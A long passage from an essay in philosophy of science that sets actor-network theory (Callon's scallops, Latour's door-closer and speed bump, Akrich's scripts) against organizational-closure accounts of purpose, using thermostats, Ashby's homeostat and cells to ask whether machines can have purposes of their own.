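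A theorist of organizational closure would accept describing fishermen and scallops in the same terms, since both are living things with something to lose, but would object to extending this treatment to currents and nets. That objection depends on a distinction between living and nonliving things, whereas Callon set out to remove the distinction between society and nature.

Callon knew he was leaving something out. In a note, he warned against reading his phrases as anthropomorphic and said it mattered little whether the scallops' conduct came from their genes or from a divine plan. The participants defined the scallops as attaching themselves, and he concluded, "They therefore act." In another note, he denied giving motives to the currents. He claimed only minimal agency for nonhumans, which is hard to dispute.

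In telling the story, Latour and Callon both seem to rely on a difference they don't explain, between things that have something at stake and things that don't. Latour asks whom the larvae should tie themselves to in order to resist their enemies, and it would be odd to ask this about the collectors. Callon gives the scallops a goal, survival, but treats the collectors as devices.

Callon could do most of what he wanted without deciding which parties had purposes. He wanted to explain power, and in particular how a few people gain the right to speak for many others. Empty nets damage the researchers' standing whether or not larvae have purposes, and whether a current or a starfish emptied them. If he had sorted the parties this way first, he might have treated the scallops as mere background and missed how much the researchers' authority over the fishermen depended on them.

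Callon did need it for one question about power, which is whether the represented are better or worse off. The researchers wanted more scallops so that fishermen could go on selling them. That would have been good for the stock, but an individual larva would have gained some protection early in life and been dredged up a few years later. When Callon writes that the scallops "want to survive", he does not separate the animal from the population. Organizational theorists can say fairly easily what is good for the animal, but their difficulties with reproduction suggest that they would find it harder to say what is good for the population.

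The anthropologist Tim Ingold limits agency differently, in a fable where a spider argues with an ant that stands for actor-network theory. Bråten, in *Ant, spider and DNA*, summarizes the spider's position as the view that only attentive beings can act. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *tim ingold the liveliness of the living* (2011), Ingold says that what swims is a fish-in-water, and that anyone who cuts living things off from the currents around them cannot revive them with a "magical dust" of agency. Results from the collectors give this slight support, since scallops grew poorly where packed straw kept the water from moving. But a larva may not meet the test of attention, because the researchers described it as letting itself sink and anchoring to the first obstacle it meets. The organizational test is less demanding and clearly includes the larva.

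### Collins and Yearley's objection

The British sociologists of science Harry Collins and Steven Yearley thought that Callon's symmetry conceded too much to scientists. Collins's own rule for studying scientific disputes, quoted in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, was that sociologists must treat the natural world "as though it did not affect our perception of it". Such a rule is meant to stop sociologists from explaining an agreement among scientists by saying that the scientists were right, since whether they were right was the matter in dispute. Sociologists must instead explain the agreement by what people do and say.

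Callon broke this rule. He wrote that establishing that larvae anchor required the scallops' complicity as much as the fishermen's. Collins and Yearley (1992), in *Epistemological chicken*, replied that someone then has to find out what the scallops did, and that scallop scientists are the people qualified to do so. Callon, who was not one, could offer an amateur's opinion or repeat what the scientists said, which would restore the authority on nature that sociologists had spent years questioning. The title refers to the game of running across a road in front of traffic. Each new school of sociologists had dared to doubt more than the last, and Collins and Yearley thought the most daring school had returned to the conventional view of science.

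Callon's text gives them some support. He treats the researchers' statement that the Breton and Japanese scallops differ in species as beyond question, on the ground that nobody contradicted it. He explains the decline at Brest without asking who established the causes. He also says that it is the researchers who reveal, in the end, whether anchoring exists. (It doesn't help that he twice calls scallops crustaceans. They are mollusks.)

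Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, answered Collins and Yearley in the same volume. They took the charge to be that they were bringing back naturalism and, because of Latour's essay on door-closers and the tasks people hand over to them, technical determinism. They replied that Collins and Yearley recognized only two sources of explanation, nature and society, so whatever a sociologist took from one had to go to the other. Latour and Callon wanted to start from neither. They argued that what scallops are and what fishermen want both result from building alliances, so neither can explain how that work turned out.

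This reply is convincing about disputes that are still open. Someone who simply deferred to the three researchers could not have described how their authority over the scallops rose and then collapsed, and Callon carefully attributes the explanations for the empty nets to them. He does say in his own voice that the nets were empty, but seeing that requires no expertise in marine biology. The objection is stronger on the question of why they were empty, which Callon does not answer himself and could not have answered without the biologists.

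The claim that a larva has a stake in anchoring also comes from biology, since biologists had to learn that the animal makes its own threads and what they do for it. Organizational theorists borrow such findings openly. Callon accepts what no participant disputes, and no one at St Brieuc disputed that the scallops were alive and the nets were not, so he could have borrowed these findings too.

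## The door-closer and the speed bump: what a machine does for others

On a freezing day in February, someone posted a handwritten notice on a door at La Halle aux Cuirs, a building in Paris that housed a center for the history of science. It read, "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed." In French, a *groom* is an automatic door-closer, after a brand name. Latour wrote an essay about the notice, *Mixing Humans with Non-Humans* (1988), under the pseudonym Jim Johnson. He expanded the essay under his own name in *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992).

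Unlike a scallop, a door-closer is not alive, but it obviously has a function. Latour was less interested in why it has one than in how sociologists explain social order. He complained that they rely on ties between people and moral rules, find these too weak, and overlook the devices that do much to maintain that order. He compared these devices to the missing mass that physicists look for in the universe.

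### Imagining the work without the device

Latour starts with the hinge. People can't get through a solid wall, but a hole in it lets in cold, noise and rats. Without doors, anyone who wanted both shelter and a way in would have to break through the wall and rebuild it each time. Latour tells the reader to write that work in one column and the gentle push that a hinged door needs in the other. The difference is the work that the carpenter has handed to the hinge, a transfer Latour calls delegation. His general rule is to find out what a nonhuman does by imagining what other people or things would have to do without it. He writes that this "exactly sizes up the role, or function" of the device.

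Hinges don't make people close doors, however. The center could train every visitor to do it, or hire a porter and train only one person. But porters cost money, and one who has been reliable for two months may fall asleep tomorrow. Porters also need supervision every day, whereas nearly all the work on a hinge is done at installation, and after that it needs a little oil.

A strong spring is cheaper than a porter, but it slams the door. People have to go through quickly and keep their distance from the person in front. Those who work in the building learn this, but strangers get bloody noses. Latour calls the behavior that a device imposes back on its users "prescription". A weak spring would require less care but leave the door ajar.

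Latour much preferred the hydraulic closer, which adds a piston to the spring. It stores the energy of each person who opens the door and releases it slowly. People need strength instead of speed to get through, so Latour's little nephews and his grandmother could not get in without help, and people carrying furniture or packages had trouble too.

The two columns help us notice work that people have stopped seeing, but they work less well as a definition of function, because what people "have to" do depends on what they want. Without the closer, someone has to shut the door only if someone wants the room to stay warm. If the managers wanted to keep small children out, then without the closer they would have to post a guard, so by the same exercise keeping children out would be the closer's function. Latour is surely right to treat this effect as a drawback, but nothing in the columns shows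 that it is one. They measure how much a device contributes to a task that somebody has already chosen.

Latour knew the dangers Collins had pointed out in this kind of reasoning, and said he was using it only to sketch his approach. He thought that in practice people say or write down what a device is supposed to do.

### Scripts and programs of action

Madeleine Akrich (1992), whose work Latour drew on, argued in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* that designers build their expectations of users into a device. She called the result a script because, like a film script, it sets out the actors, the space they act in and what they are supposed to do. Real users may ignore the script or never appear, so she compared the users designers imagined with the ones they got.

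One of her cases was a lighting kit for developing countries, with a solar panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp. A French government agency backed it, partly to create a market for French solar cells. The designers feared people would damage the kit by tampering with it, so they chose nonstandard plugs and watertight batteries. They kept the wires short to avoid losing power, and left out a separate switch because someone might use it to get into the circuit.

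In Africa, Akrich found that the wires did not suit rooms of different sizes and that markets outside the capital did not sell the right lamps or batteries. The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach. The contractor told users not to call a local electrician and promised to visit twice a year.

Each of these choices made sense for the clients, the agency donating the kits and the governments receiving them. They wanted a kit that would work under all circumstances, which to the designers meant one that nobody could interfere with. The people who lived with it wanted a lamp they could turn off. Both groups agreed that the kit was for lighting, but they judged it by different standards.

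Akrich also doubted that two devices with the same function can replace each other. In rural Senegal, youth groups rented out generators that an administration had bought for them. The renter paid for the fuel, so the fuel tank separated the cost of buying a generator from the cost of running it, and made it easy to see who owed what. A solar panel could also have supplied electricity, but it has no tank, so a village would have needed another way to share the costs. An engineer who described both devices only as sources of current would miss this difference.

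In a glossary for the same book, Akrich and Latour added two terms. A program of action is the series of steps that people and devices are supposed to carry out, written as if it were a set of instructions. An antiprogram is any course of action that conflicts with it. For example, a hotel manager wants guests to leave their keys at the front desk, but guests forget. The manager asks them to do it, then puts up a notice, then attaches a heavy weight to each key. With each step, more guests leave their keys.

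Latour's favorite example was a key he found in Berlin, where tenants tended to forget to lock the front door. The key has the same shape at both ends. After unlocking the door, a tenant cannot pull the key back out. To recover it, the tenant must push it through the lock to the other side and turn it again, which locks the door. This fails if the tenant turns the key while the door is open, because the bolt then keeps the door from closing.

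According to the glossary, what counts as the program or the antiprogram depends on the observer. A burglar in Berlin, for example, would swap the two labels. The terms are therefore useful for recording a dispute over what a device should do, but not for determining whose side decides what it is for.

### The speed bump and the gun

Latour's speed bump and gun examples both appear in *On Technical Mediation* (1994), a paper that grew out of three lectures and that he reworked in *Pandora's Hope* (1999). In the speed bump example, a university wants drivers to slow down on campus. It could use a sign to ask them to think of the students. Instead, its engineers lay a concrete speed bump, which the French call a sleeping policeman, across the road, and drivers slow down to protect their suspension. From a window, the chancellor would see cars slow down in either case.

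Latour uses the speed bump to show that delegation can change the material of an instruction as well as its wording. The university gains permanent enforcement, because the bump still slows cars at three in the morning, after the engineers who decided to install it have gone home. But the university also loses the judgment of a police officer, who would wave through an ambulance that the bump slows.

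The gun is a harder case. Campaigners for gun control say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association replies that people kill people. Latour takes the first slogan to mean that a gun turns a law-abiding citizen into a killer, and the second to mean that a gun is a neutral tool whose holder was already good or bad. He admits to caricaturing both. He objects that each side decides what the person and the gun are before considering what happens when they come together.

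Latour imagines an angry person who wants revenge, is not strong enough to take it, and picks up a gun. The original plan may go ahead with a better tool, as the NRA would have it, or the gun may take over and the person may do what guns are made to do. Latour thinks a third outcome is more common, in which a new goal appears that neither had before. For example, someone who only wanted to injure now wants to kill. The actor is then the combination of the two, "a citizen-gun, a gun-citizen", and Latour concludes that they must share responsibility for the act.

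Latour offers no evidence about how often the third outcome happens, but holding a gun plausibly changes what people want. It is less clear that the person and the gun together want anything. In his example, only the person wants to kill, even though the gun changed that person's goal.

Latour avoids this difficulty by saying that humans and nonhumans alike can have goals, "or functions, as engineers prefer to say". But a goal differs from a function. If the gun jams, the person may reach for a knife, or be relieved. The gun's function is to fire when someone pulls the trigger, because a manufacturer built it to do so. Using one word for both helps describe how people and tools combine, but it cannot show that a device has a purpose of its own, because that question depends on the distinction between goals and functions.

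Latour considers an objection close to the organizational theorists' own, that women make computer chips, "but no computer has ever made women". He answers that nobody acts alone. In his examples, a chimpanzee and a sharpened stick reach the banana together, and the U.S. Air Force flies, not the B-52. This is a good account of who acts, but the objection was that computers don't make the people who make them.

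He comes closer when he recalls the idea, found in Marx, Bergson and others, that people are the products of their own tools. Toolmaking may well have shaped human hands and brains. If so, people and tools might together form a system that maintains itself, though a stone ax alone would not be such a system, just as a single enzyme is not.

### Andrew and the hybrid collective

Latour's pair is a small example of a hybrid *collectif*, Callon and Law's term for an arrangement of people and things that acts as a whole. Callon and Law (1997) illustrate it in *After the individual in society* with Andrew, the energetic director of a large British laboratory. They imagine taking away his telephones, his fax machine, his secretary, the reports on his desk and the trains and planes to Brussels. His staff would begin to ignore him or treat him as a porter, and they conclude that he would no longer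 be a strategist.

Callon and Law then give Andrew everything back and follow him into a meeting. The laboratory's most important project is short of staff and will probably fall behind, though the delay isn't visible yet. Andrew knows because scientists record their time on forms, administrators check and code the forms, and he receives a table of the figures. Without the table he could not step in early. Callon and Law infer that strategic action is "a collective property". On their account, agency is an effect of how people and materials are arranged, rather than something that starts in Andrew and passes through his equipment.

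This is Latour's exercise again, applied to a person's surroundings, and it has a similar weakness. Taking something away shows that Andrew depends on it, but not that it shares in his planning. He would also stop planning without oxygen, yet Callon and Law do not include air in what makes up Andrew-the-strategist. They list things that bring him information or carry out his decisions. That selection is sensible, but the thought experiment doesn't supply the reason it needs.

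The two removals also differ. Without his fax machine, Andrew would probably look for another, whereas the machine would stay where it was if he were gone. Callon and Law would reply that this difference itself results from earlier arrangements. They refuse to start from differences between people and things, though they do not deny them. Even so, predicting how the laboratory would respond to a loss requires knowing which of its parts look for replacements.

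Near the end of the article, they come unexpectedly close to organizational theory when they compare a strategic arrangement to a cybernetic loop, which feeds back on itself, tends to regulate itself and forms something of a boundary between inside and outside. They treat this as one popular pattern among many. An organizational theorist would require more than regulation, since even a thermostat regulates, and would ask whether the loop also produces its own parts.

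### Intermediaries and mediators

How much a device contributes to an action also depends on whether it changes what passes through it. In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour (2005) calls something a mediator if it alters the action it passes on, and an intermediary if it passes the action on unchanged, so that knowing what goes in is enough to know what comes out. (Some earlier writers used "intermediary" more loosely; Stalder, for example, applied it to anything that actors pass among themselves, including texts and money.) The NRA treats the gun as an intermediary, while its opponents, as Latour describes them, come close to treating the gunman as one.

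The same thing can be an intermediary at one time and a mediator at another. During a lecture, nobody thinks about the overhead projector until it breaks down. Then repairers gather around, adjusting a lens and tightening a bulb, and people notice that the projector has many parts, each of which might be causing the trouble. They forget about it again once it works.

For this reason, Latour recommends that researchers study breakdowns. He also suggests watching engineers while a design is still in dispute, observing people who don't yet know how to use a device, and using archives to reconstruct the time when a now familiar device was new.

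A mediator need not be faulty. The strong spring at La Halle aux Cuirs worked as a spring should and still caused a bloody nose. The hydraulic closer could be an intermediary and a mediator at once. For an employee with free hands, it carried out the instruction to keep the door shut and added nothing significant. For Latour's grandmother, it changed that instruction by in effect locking the door. Whether a device alters an action is therefore a different question from whether it performs its function well.

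### For whom is a broken closer broken?

The door-closer can do its job badly, by slamming the door or leaving it ajar. Like an empty scallop collector, it then fails only by the standards of the people who rely on it. Those standards also depend on other devices. Shutting the door would have little point in a building without heating, and leaving it slightly ajar might count as a serious failure if the door had an alarm.

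Organizational theorists would call the door-closer's purpose extrinsic, because the device does not produce or maintain its own parts. It takes energy from everyone who comes in, but that energy only moves the door, and each swing wears the spring a little.

Despite his talk of grooms and strikes, Latour agrees with organizational theorists that examining the door-closer alone will not reveal its function. He points out that the closer cannot bring people to the building, and that its work depends on roads, maps and visitors who think the center is worth the trip.

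The two accounts disagree about how to treat the things a setting needs. Akrich and Latour call lining up the actors that keep a setting in existence "conscription". In their example, a bar needs whiskey manufacturers, advertising, friends to drink with and a spell of hot weather. The bar's payments for whiskey help keep the manufacturers in business, but nothing the bar does affects the weather. Only an organizational theorist would separate the manufacturers from the weather.

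Dividing the closer's list in the same way gives a less clear result than one might expect, because the closer seems to be part of a loop. It keeps the historians warm, and they, or whoever runs their building, have it repaired. Mossio and colleagues allowed that holding up eyeglasses might be a secondary function of the nose, so they might also have to allow the closer a function in some larger system of people and buildings. But the closer would still be serving something other than itself, since that system would be maintaining its people and would repair the closer only as long as they wanted the door shut.

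The spring in the door-closer at La Halle aux Cuirs failed, though the piston kept working. This was a nuisance for the historians, but it would have been convenient for someone delivering a filing cabinet that day, and Latour's grandmother might have managed the door by herself. All of them could still agree that the closer was broken.

A device is broken when it no longer does what its makers, and the people who keep it in place, expect of devices of its kind. A door-closer in perfect order can therefore still be bad for the grandmother, and a closer is not broken just because someone has wedged the door open. People can disagree about whether they want the door shut and still agree about what the closer is for. To that extent, its function depends less on the observer than the glossary's remark about programs and antiprograms might suggest.

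Whether the door-closer's failure matters still depends on people. Suppose the center moves out, nobody else moves in, and the spring snaps the following winter. A locksmith would rightly call the closer broken, but nobody is colder and the closer is no worse off. If a hermit's heart fails, the hermit suffers the loss even with nobody else around.

Latour insisted that the notice was accurate and that the closer really was on strike. In a footnote, he mentions a five-day strike by students at ESSEC, a French school of management, who demanded a door-closer for their freezing cafeteria. The students wanted to be warm, and the school could end their strike by meeting their demand, whereas somebody had to replace a spring to end the one at La Halle aux Cuirs.

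## The thermostat: does a self-correcting machine have a purpose of its own?

A door-closer pushes a door shut in the same way whether the room is warm or freezing, but a thermostat responds to the temperature it helps control. The simplest kind contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts when heated. As the room cools, the strip bends and closes a switch that turns on the heater. As the room warms up, the strip bends back and the heater goes off. If someone leaves a window open, the heater runs for longer, even if nobody notices the draft.

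A thermostat works by negative feedback, which means that a change in temperature sets off a response that reduces the change. In a 1943 paper that helped found cybernetics, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow used feedback to explain purposeful behavior in both animals and machines. If they were right, a thermostat has a purpose in much the way an animal does.

The two sides have come closest to a direct exchange over this claim. The journal *Biological Theory* invited essays on agency from both and published them in 2023. In *What Is Agency?* (2023), Andrew Pickering says the thermostat has a goal of its own. Louis Virenque and Matteo Mossio, writing for the organizational side, do not discuss thermostats, but what they say about machines implies that a thermostat has no goal of its own. Neither essay responds to the other. Moss reviewed them in 2024 and found fault with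 both.

### Islands of stability

Pickering, a historian and sociologist of science, places his own work alongside actor-network theory in the "posthumanist" wing of science and technology studies. He contrasts this with a humanist wing that explains events by human goals and interests. He starts from minimal agency, which is just doing something, and finds it everywhere in the living and nonliving world.

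His example is physicists' search for free quarks from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s. Quarks are the particles that make up protons and neutrons, and nobody had found one on its own. The experimenters floated small grains of graphite, and later small steel cylinders, in a magnetic field. They then used a pair of metal plates to apply an electric field from the side, and worked out each sample's charge from how it moved. A charge one-third the size of an electron's would have been evidence of a free quark.

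The samples repeatedly behaved in ways that the physicists' theories of their apparatus did not predict. Early on, for example, the physicists got credible results by moving the plates farther apart, although in theory the plates should have been as close together as possible. They eventually revised their theories, but they mainly responded by altering the apparatus and seeing what it did next. Pickering calls this back-and-forth a "dance of agency".

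Sometimes the surprises stop for a while and an arrangement behaves reliably. Pickering calls such an arrangement an "island of stability", and he finds it reasonable to speak of an instrument or a machine as an agent only in this case. He thinks agency is everywhere, but agents form only when an arrangement settles down, and they fade away when it becomes unreliable. Each agent consists of smaller ones, such as power supplies and circuits. Similarly, in actor-network theory, people treat a black box as a single actor only while it is stable.

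Pickering distinguishes goals from functions, terms Latour had used interchangeably. He writes that the quark apparatus had no goal of its own and "simply did something". Only the physicists had a purpose, which was to gain knowledge. But he thinks some nonhumans do have goals of their own.

### The number on the dial

According to Pickering, a thermostat has an intrinsic goal of keeping a room's temperature constant. None of its parts has this goal, since the strip only bends and the switch only opens and closes. The goal comes from how the parts are arranged. Together with the room, they form a closed loop in which the thermostat controls the heat, the heat determines the temperature, and the temperature affects the thermostat. An agent with a goal is therefore a special arrangement of agents in the minimal sense.

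This goes further than actor-network theory usually does, because it specifies what a collection of things needs, beyond acting, to pursue a goal. It also fits how people explain what thermostats do. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, calls a system purposive if it reaches an end under varied conditions, either by keeping to its course despite disturbances or by changing course to allow for them. A cheetah chasing a gazelle would have turned left if the gazelle had, and the heater would have run for less time if the window had been shut. "To keep the room at 20 degrees" is a good answer to why the heater ran all night, and more informative than a description of the strip.

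Fulda still does not count the thermostat as an agent, because its goal is derivative, meaning that its design determines the goal. Bich and Menatti (2025) make a related point in *Homeostasis and Health*, which is that a user chooses the temperature. The loop explains how the room stays near 20 degrees but not why it should be 20. If a guest turns the dial down to 15, the thermostat will hold the room at 15 just as well, and nothing in the loop makes 15 a worse temperature than 20.

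Breakdowns cause more trouble for Pickering. Suppose dust keeps the switch from closing and the room goes cold. Most people would say the thermostat has failed, but the dust has also broken the loop. If the goal exists only as long as the loop does, the thermostat no longer has a goal to fail at. Pickering could reply that it had one until the dust got in. Even so, the breakdown would be the end of an agent rather than a failure by one. People who call it a failure are judging it by what thermostats are for, so the account has to include manufacturers and users again.

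### Ashby's homeostat

Some of these objections might not apply to a more sophisticated machine. In 1948, Ross Ashby, a British research psychiatrist, built the homeostat to help him understand the brain. Its units sent electric currents to one another. If the currents did not settle toward zero, each unit kept changing its own resistor values at random until they did. Each unit had 25 possible settings, so Ashby's usual group of four had 390,625 possible combinations.

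Ezequiel Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides on Ashby's theory, describes the principle as double feedback. One loop runs between a system and its surroundings, as in a thermostat. The other runs through what Ashby called essential variables, which in an animal are quantities, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for it to survive. When an essential variable goes out of bounds, it changes the settings that govern the system's behavior. If the whole then reaches a new equilibrium, it has adapted.

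If an installer connects an ordinary thermostat backwards, so that the heater comes on when the room is hot, it will go on heating the room until someone intervenes. A thermostat with Ashby's extra loop would change its own connections once the room got too hot, and keep changing them until it found an arrangement that let the room cool. Pickering sums up the difference by saying that a thermostat responds to its environment, whereas a homeostat "interrogates it".

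Pickering acknowledges that the homeostat's search is limited because the number of settings is fixed. Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), a short introduction to Ashby's paper of that name, adds that Ashby attributed the machine's novel behavior purely to the random changes and saw no need for an innate tendency toward change. The homeostat could try any of its settings to bring the currents down, but it could not change its standard of success from small currents to large ones.

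Daniel Nicholson's *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013) quotes a harsher objection, made in 1957 by Cossa, a writer on cybernetics. Cossa held that an animal knocked off balance tries one response after another in order to survive, while the homeostat runs through its combinations only because Ashby wanted it to. But Ashby's wishes can't be the whole reason to deny the homeostat a purpose of its own. Nicholson himself allows that if synthetic biologists ever built a living system from scratch, it would act on its own behalf, and presumably they would have wanted it to. Cossa's better point is that the animal's search has an ultimate aim and the machine's does not. An animal dies if it never regains its balance, whereas a homeostat that never finds equilibrium goes on switching without damage to its resistors.

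### Virenque and Mossio on machines

For Virenque and Mossio, agency is the aspect of organizational closure that governs how an organism interacts with its surroundings. A foraging rabbit, for example, uses its legs and jaws to get the food its body needs to maintain them. Closure alone does not make a system an agent, and they note that an ecosystem might turn out to have closure without being one.

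Virenque and Mossio say that machines exist because they are means to the goals of a third party. This may be a person, an animal or a "more complex socio-technical community", which would include people, devices and institutions. An office thermostat, for instance, might serve the employees, the landlord who pays for the gas and a government with energy-saving targets. An actor-network theorist could usefully study who these parties are and how they agreed on 19 degrees. Virenque and Mossio need only conclude that the thermostat itself is not one of the parties whose goals it serves.

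Both essays refer to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each animal lives in a world made up of the few things it can sense and respond to. Pickering compares the thermostat, which responds only to temperature, with Uexküll's example of the tick. Virenque and Mossio are more interested in what things are worth to an organism. They borrow the example of sucrose, which is food for a bacterium because of the bacterium's metabolism, not just the molecule's structure. A thermostat is as selective as a tick, but it is unharmed if it never registers a cold room, whereas a tick starves if it never finds a warm animal.

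### Feedback and closure

Pickering and the organizational theorists both talk about closed loops, which makes their positions look more alike than they are. Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, separate the two meanings. Feedback is a circle of processes. In its basic form it depends on a single constraint, and that constraint would exist without the circle. Closure is a circle of constraints that produce and maintain one another. The thermostat and two parts of the toy cell described earlier show the contrast:

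```
Thermostat (an arrow means "changes the state of")
  room temperature --> strip --> switch --> heater --> room temperature

Cell (an arrow means "helps to produce")
  enzyme --> membrane --> enzyme
```

In *Glycemia Regulation*, Bich, Mossio and Soto (2020) take the five components of a feedback loop from a standard teaching account: a device that sets the target, a sensor, a detector that compares the reading with the target, a controller, and an effector that changes the temperature or whatever else the loop controls. In a simple thermostat, the dial sets the target, the strip senses the temperature and does the comparing, the switch is the controller, and the heater is the effector. Each cycle of heating leaves these parts unchanged, apart from some wear on the switch, and heating can't make a new switch, so the thermostat has feedback without closure.

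Cells also use feedback. In a common arrangement, an enzyme speeds up an early step in a chain of reactions, and the final product binds to the enzyme and slows it down. When the product builds up, the cell makes less of it, so the loop regulates the product roughly as a thermostat regulates heat. But the cell also makes the enzyme, using materials and energy that reactions like these supply. To an organizational theorist, this is the only difference that matters between the two systems, and an engineer could draw both feedback loops the same way without showing it.

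Some devices help preserve themselves. A thermostat in an Antarctic hut would protect itself by keeping the hut warm if its plastic casing were of a kind that cracks in extreme cold. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives to its charger when its battery runs low does more, because it obtains the energy it runs on. Neither device has closure, because preventing a crack does not produce any part of the thermostat, and charging the battery does not replace the vacuum cleaner's worn brushes.

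Both devices still contribute to their own continued existence, so why should purpose begin only with closure? Organizational theorists have not entirely settled this. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) judge closure "highly unlikely" outside biology, but they consider it controversial whether simpler systems that help to sustain themselves, such as flames, determine themselves in some weaker sense. If such systems do, the vacuum cleaner might also have a trace of purpose, even though it depends on its owner for new brushes.

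### Pickering's quarrel with Nicholson

Nicholson argued in 2013 that the most significant difference between organisms and machines is that organisms have intrinsic purposes and machines have extrinsic ones. Pickering calls this "overdrawn". He writes that it seems "forced" to deny intrinsic purposes to thermostats, homeostats and the robot "tortoises" that Grey Walter built in 1948, which steered around obstacles toward lights and sometimes baffled him.

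Pickering does not say what is wrong with Nicholson's reasons, although Nicholson had discussed thermostats at some length. Nicholson thought the early cyberneticists mistook purposeful behavior for purpose, when very different causes can produce the same behavior. His example is the mechanical duck that Jacques de Vaucanson built in the eighteenth century. The duck swallowed grain and appeared to excrete it, and physiologists took it seriously in their debates about digestion. After Vaucanson's death, a close examination showed that the droppings did not come from the grain and that somebody had loaded them into the tail beforehand.

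The duck is a good warning against judging a machine by its behavior alone, but a thermostat really does control the temperature, and Pickering appeals to its inner arrangement as well as its behavior. Nicholson relies more heavily on the claim that a thermostat does not work to preserve itself. His evidence is that a thermostat continues to exist when it is off, while an organism cannot be "switched off" without losing its structure.

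That is true of a rabbit but not of every living thing. Clinics keep human embryos frozen for years, and dry seeds and bacterial spores survive for long periods with hardly any activity. A safer way to distinguish living things from thermostats is to ask whether they produce their own parts. A thawed embryo can grow its own heart and lungs in a womb, but a thermostat can't make its own switch.

Pickering and Nicholson disagree largely because they use the word "intrinsic" differently. Pickering seems to mean that the machine pursues its goal without human involvement, while Nicholson means that the goal serves the machine. Pickering is right that a thermostat goes on regulating the temperature of an empty house. But a warm house does the thermostat little or no good, so its purpose is extrinsic in Nicholson's sense. That sense is also the one that matters for whether a machine can do anything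 for its own sake.

Pickering concedes that he finds it harder to contest the claim that organisms, unlike machines, organize themselves far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which differences in temperature and concentration have evened out. Nicholson developed this argument in *Reconceptualizing the Organism* (2018), comparing the organism to a stream instead of a machine. A thermostat keeps a room out of equilibrium with the cold street, but unlike a cell, it needs no constant flow of matter and energy to stay as it is.

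Pickering says the importance of this distinction depends on one's aims. It may not matter to someone studying how laboratories work, but it does matter to someone asking whether a machine's purposes are its own, because a system that has to keep working to exist has something to lose by stopping.

Pickering also names a possible exception. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the cyberneticists Stafford Beer and Gordon Pask experimented with metal threads that formed in a solution when an electric current passed through it. The threads organized and re-created themselves far from equilibrium. They are a better candidate than the thermostat for having a purpose of their own, though perhaps only as good as a candle flame, unless different threads did different jobs.

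### Moss's objections

Moss's objection to Pickering concerns normativity. If matter merely acts, without meeting or missing any standard, how does an island of stability come to have one? Pickering would have to answer that the standard comes from the loop, but Moss doubts that the loop is enough. He accepts that a machine may develop in complex and unpredictable ways by itself, but argues that people, who already have norms, must first set it up. The thermostat supports Moss, since its only standard is the temperature set on its dial.

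Moss's explanation of where Pickering went wrong is less convincing. Pickering's evidence for the liveliness of matter comes from experiments that surprised the experimenters. Moss infers that matter looks lawless to Pickering only because it did not do what the physicists wanted, and he sees a remnant of human-centered thinking in this. Moss may be right, but that would show only that a laboratory is a poor place to look for norms in matter, not that matter has any.

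Virenque and Mossio face a different problem. They accept Di Paolo's 2005 criticism of the original theory of autopoiesis, that a system able only to maintain itself could survive in steady conditions but could not adapt to new ones. They say that all living things do adapt and can shift to "different and new organizational regimes". Moss finds this hard to reconcile with their starting point, because if the purpose of an organism is to keep its organization going, then changing that organization looks more like giving up the purpose than achieving it.

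Virenque and Mossio reply to this kind of worry by quoting a passage that spells autonomy as "auto-nomy", meaning self-norming, and says that the organism promotes its existence on behalf of a more fundamental identity. Moss objects that this settles the matter by etymology, and asks for the mechanism by which an organization that maintains itself can also transform itself.

The 2015 article on regulation, which Moss does not discuss, contains a partial answer. Bich and colleagues distinguish a cell's basic network, which makes and repairs the cell's parts, from regulatory subsystems that modify what the network does. The basic network produces the regulator, but the regulator is triggered by changes inside or outside the cell rather than by how much of it the cell has made. The regulator then shifts the cell to another available way of working that suits the new conditions.

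They illustrate this with bacteria swimming toward food. Receptors on the bacterium detect a change in the chemicals around it and alter a protein called CheY. The altered protein detaches from the receptors and attaches to the motors that turn the flagella, the bacterium's whip-like tails. The motors reverse, and the bacterium stops swimming straight and tumbles, so it can set off in another direction. Other regulators change the metabolism itself, as when a bacterium switches from one kind of sugar to another.

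This removes much of the apparent contradiction, because the bacterium is still maintaining itself when it changes how it does so. Bich and Menatti go further and argue that organisms are never stable and stay alive mostly by changing. In a fever, for example, the body raises its own temperature and becomes less hospitable to pathogens. A programmable thermostat also changes its target at ten every night, but it follows a schedule its owner chose.

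The answer is partial because the bacterium picks from ways of working that it already has. The homeostat did the same with its 390,625 settings, so regulation of this general kind does not require closure. It also does not explain where a new way of working comes from, which was part of Moss's question. Much of that explanation must come from evolution, so a theory that locates purpose in the present organization of a single organism would need a fuller account of the organism's ancestors.

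### Norms from cooperation

Moss thinks organizational theorists have tried too early to turn "autonomy", a useful idea, into a mechanism. Kant adopted the idea of a "formative drive" from the naturalist Johann Blumenbach as a name for something nobody could yet explain, and Moss would give "autonomy" the same provisional status. He also objects that the theory portrays each organism as "looking out for number one", when cells constantly cooperate with other cells. As he notes, some organizational theorists have begun to work on autonomy beyond the individual.

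He proposes looking for the beginnings of norms in cooperation, which he suspects exists in a rudimentary form throughout nature. If so, living things would not have had to create norms out of nothing. Pickering's lively matter would already tend to form joint patterns, and a cell would be an island of stability that readily combines with others into something larger.

Moss offers three kinds of evidence. Citing Gerald Pollack and Mae-Wan Ho, he calls it well established that ordered structures form in water where it meets air or other substances. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a mixture of chemicals changes color back and forth in a regular rhythm. A 2023 study by Yashraj Chavhan, Sutirth Dey and Peter Lind found that bacteria of two very different types can respond to changes in their surroundings by forming clusters of many cells.

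The water is the weakest of these examples, because Pollack's and Ho's claims about it are controversial among chemists. The color-changing reaction is real and striking, but it is hard to see what would count as a mistake in it. When the mixture runs down and the colors stop changing, nothing has failed. Clusters of bacteria can succeed or fail at something, such as surviving, but bacteria are already alive. So the chemical examples show order but no standard of success, and the only example with such a standard is one where organizational theorists already expected to find it. Moss presents the proposal as modest, but to support it he would need an intermediate case, in which something that isn't already alive can succeed or fail.

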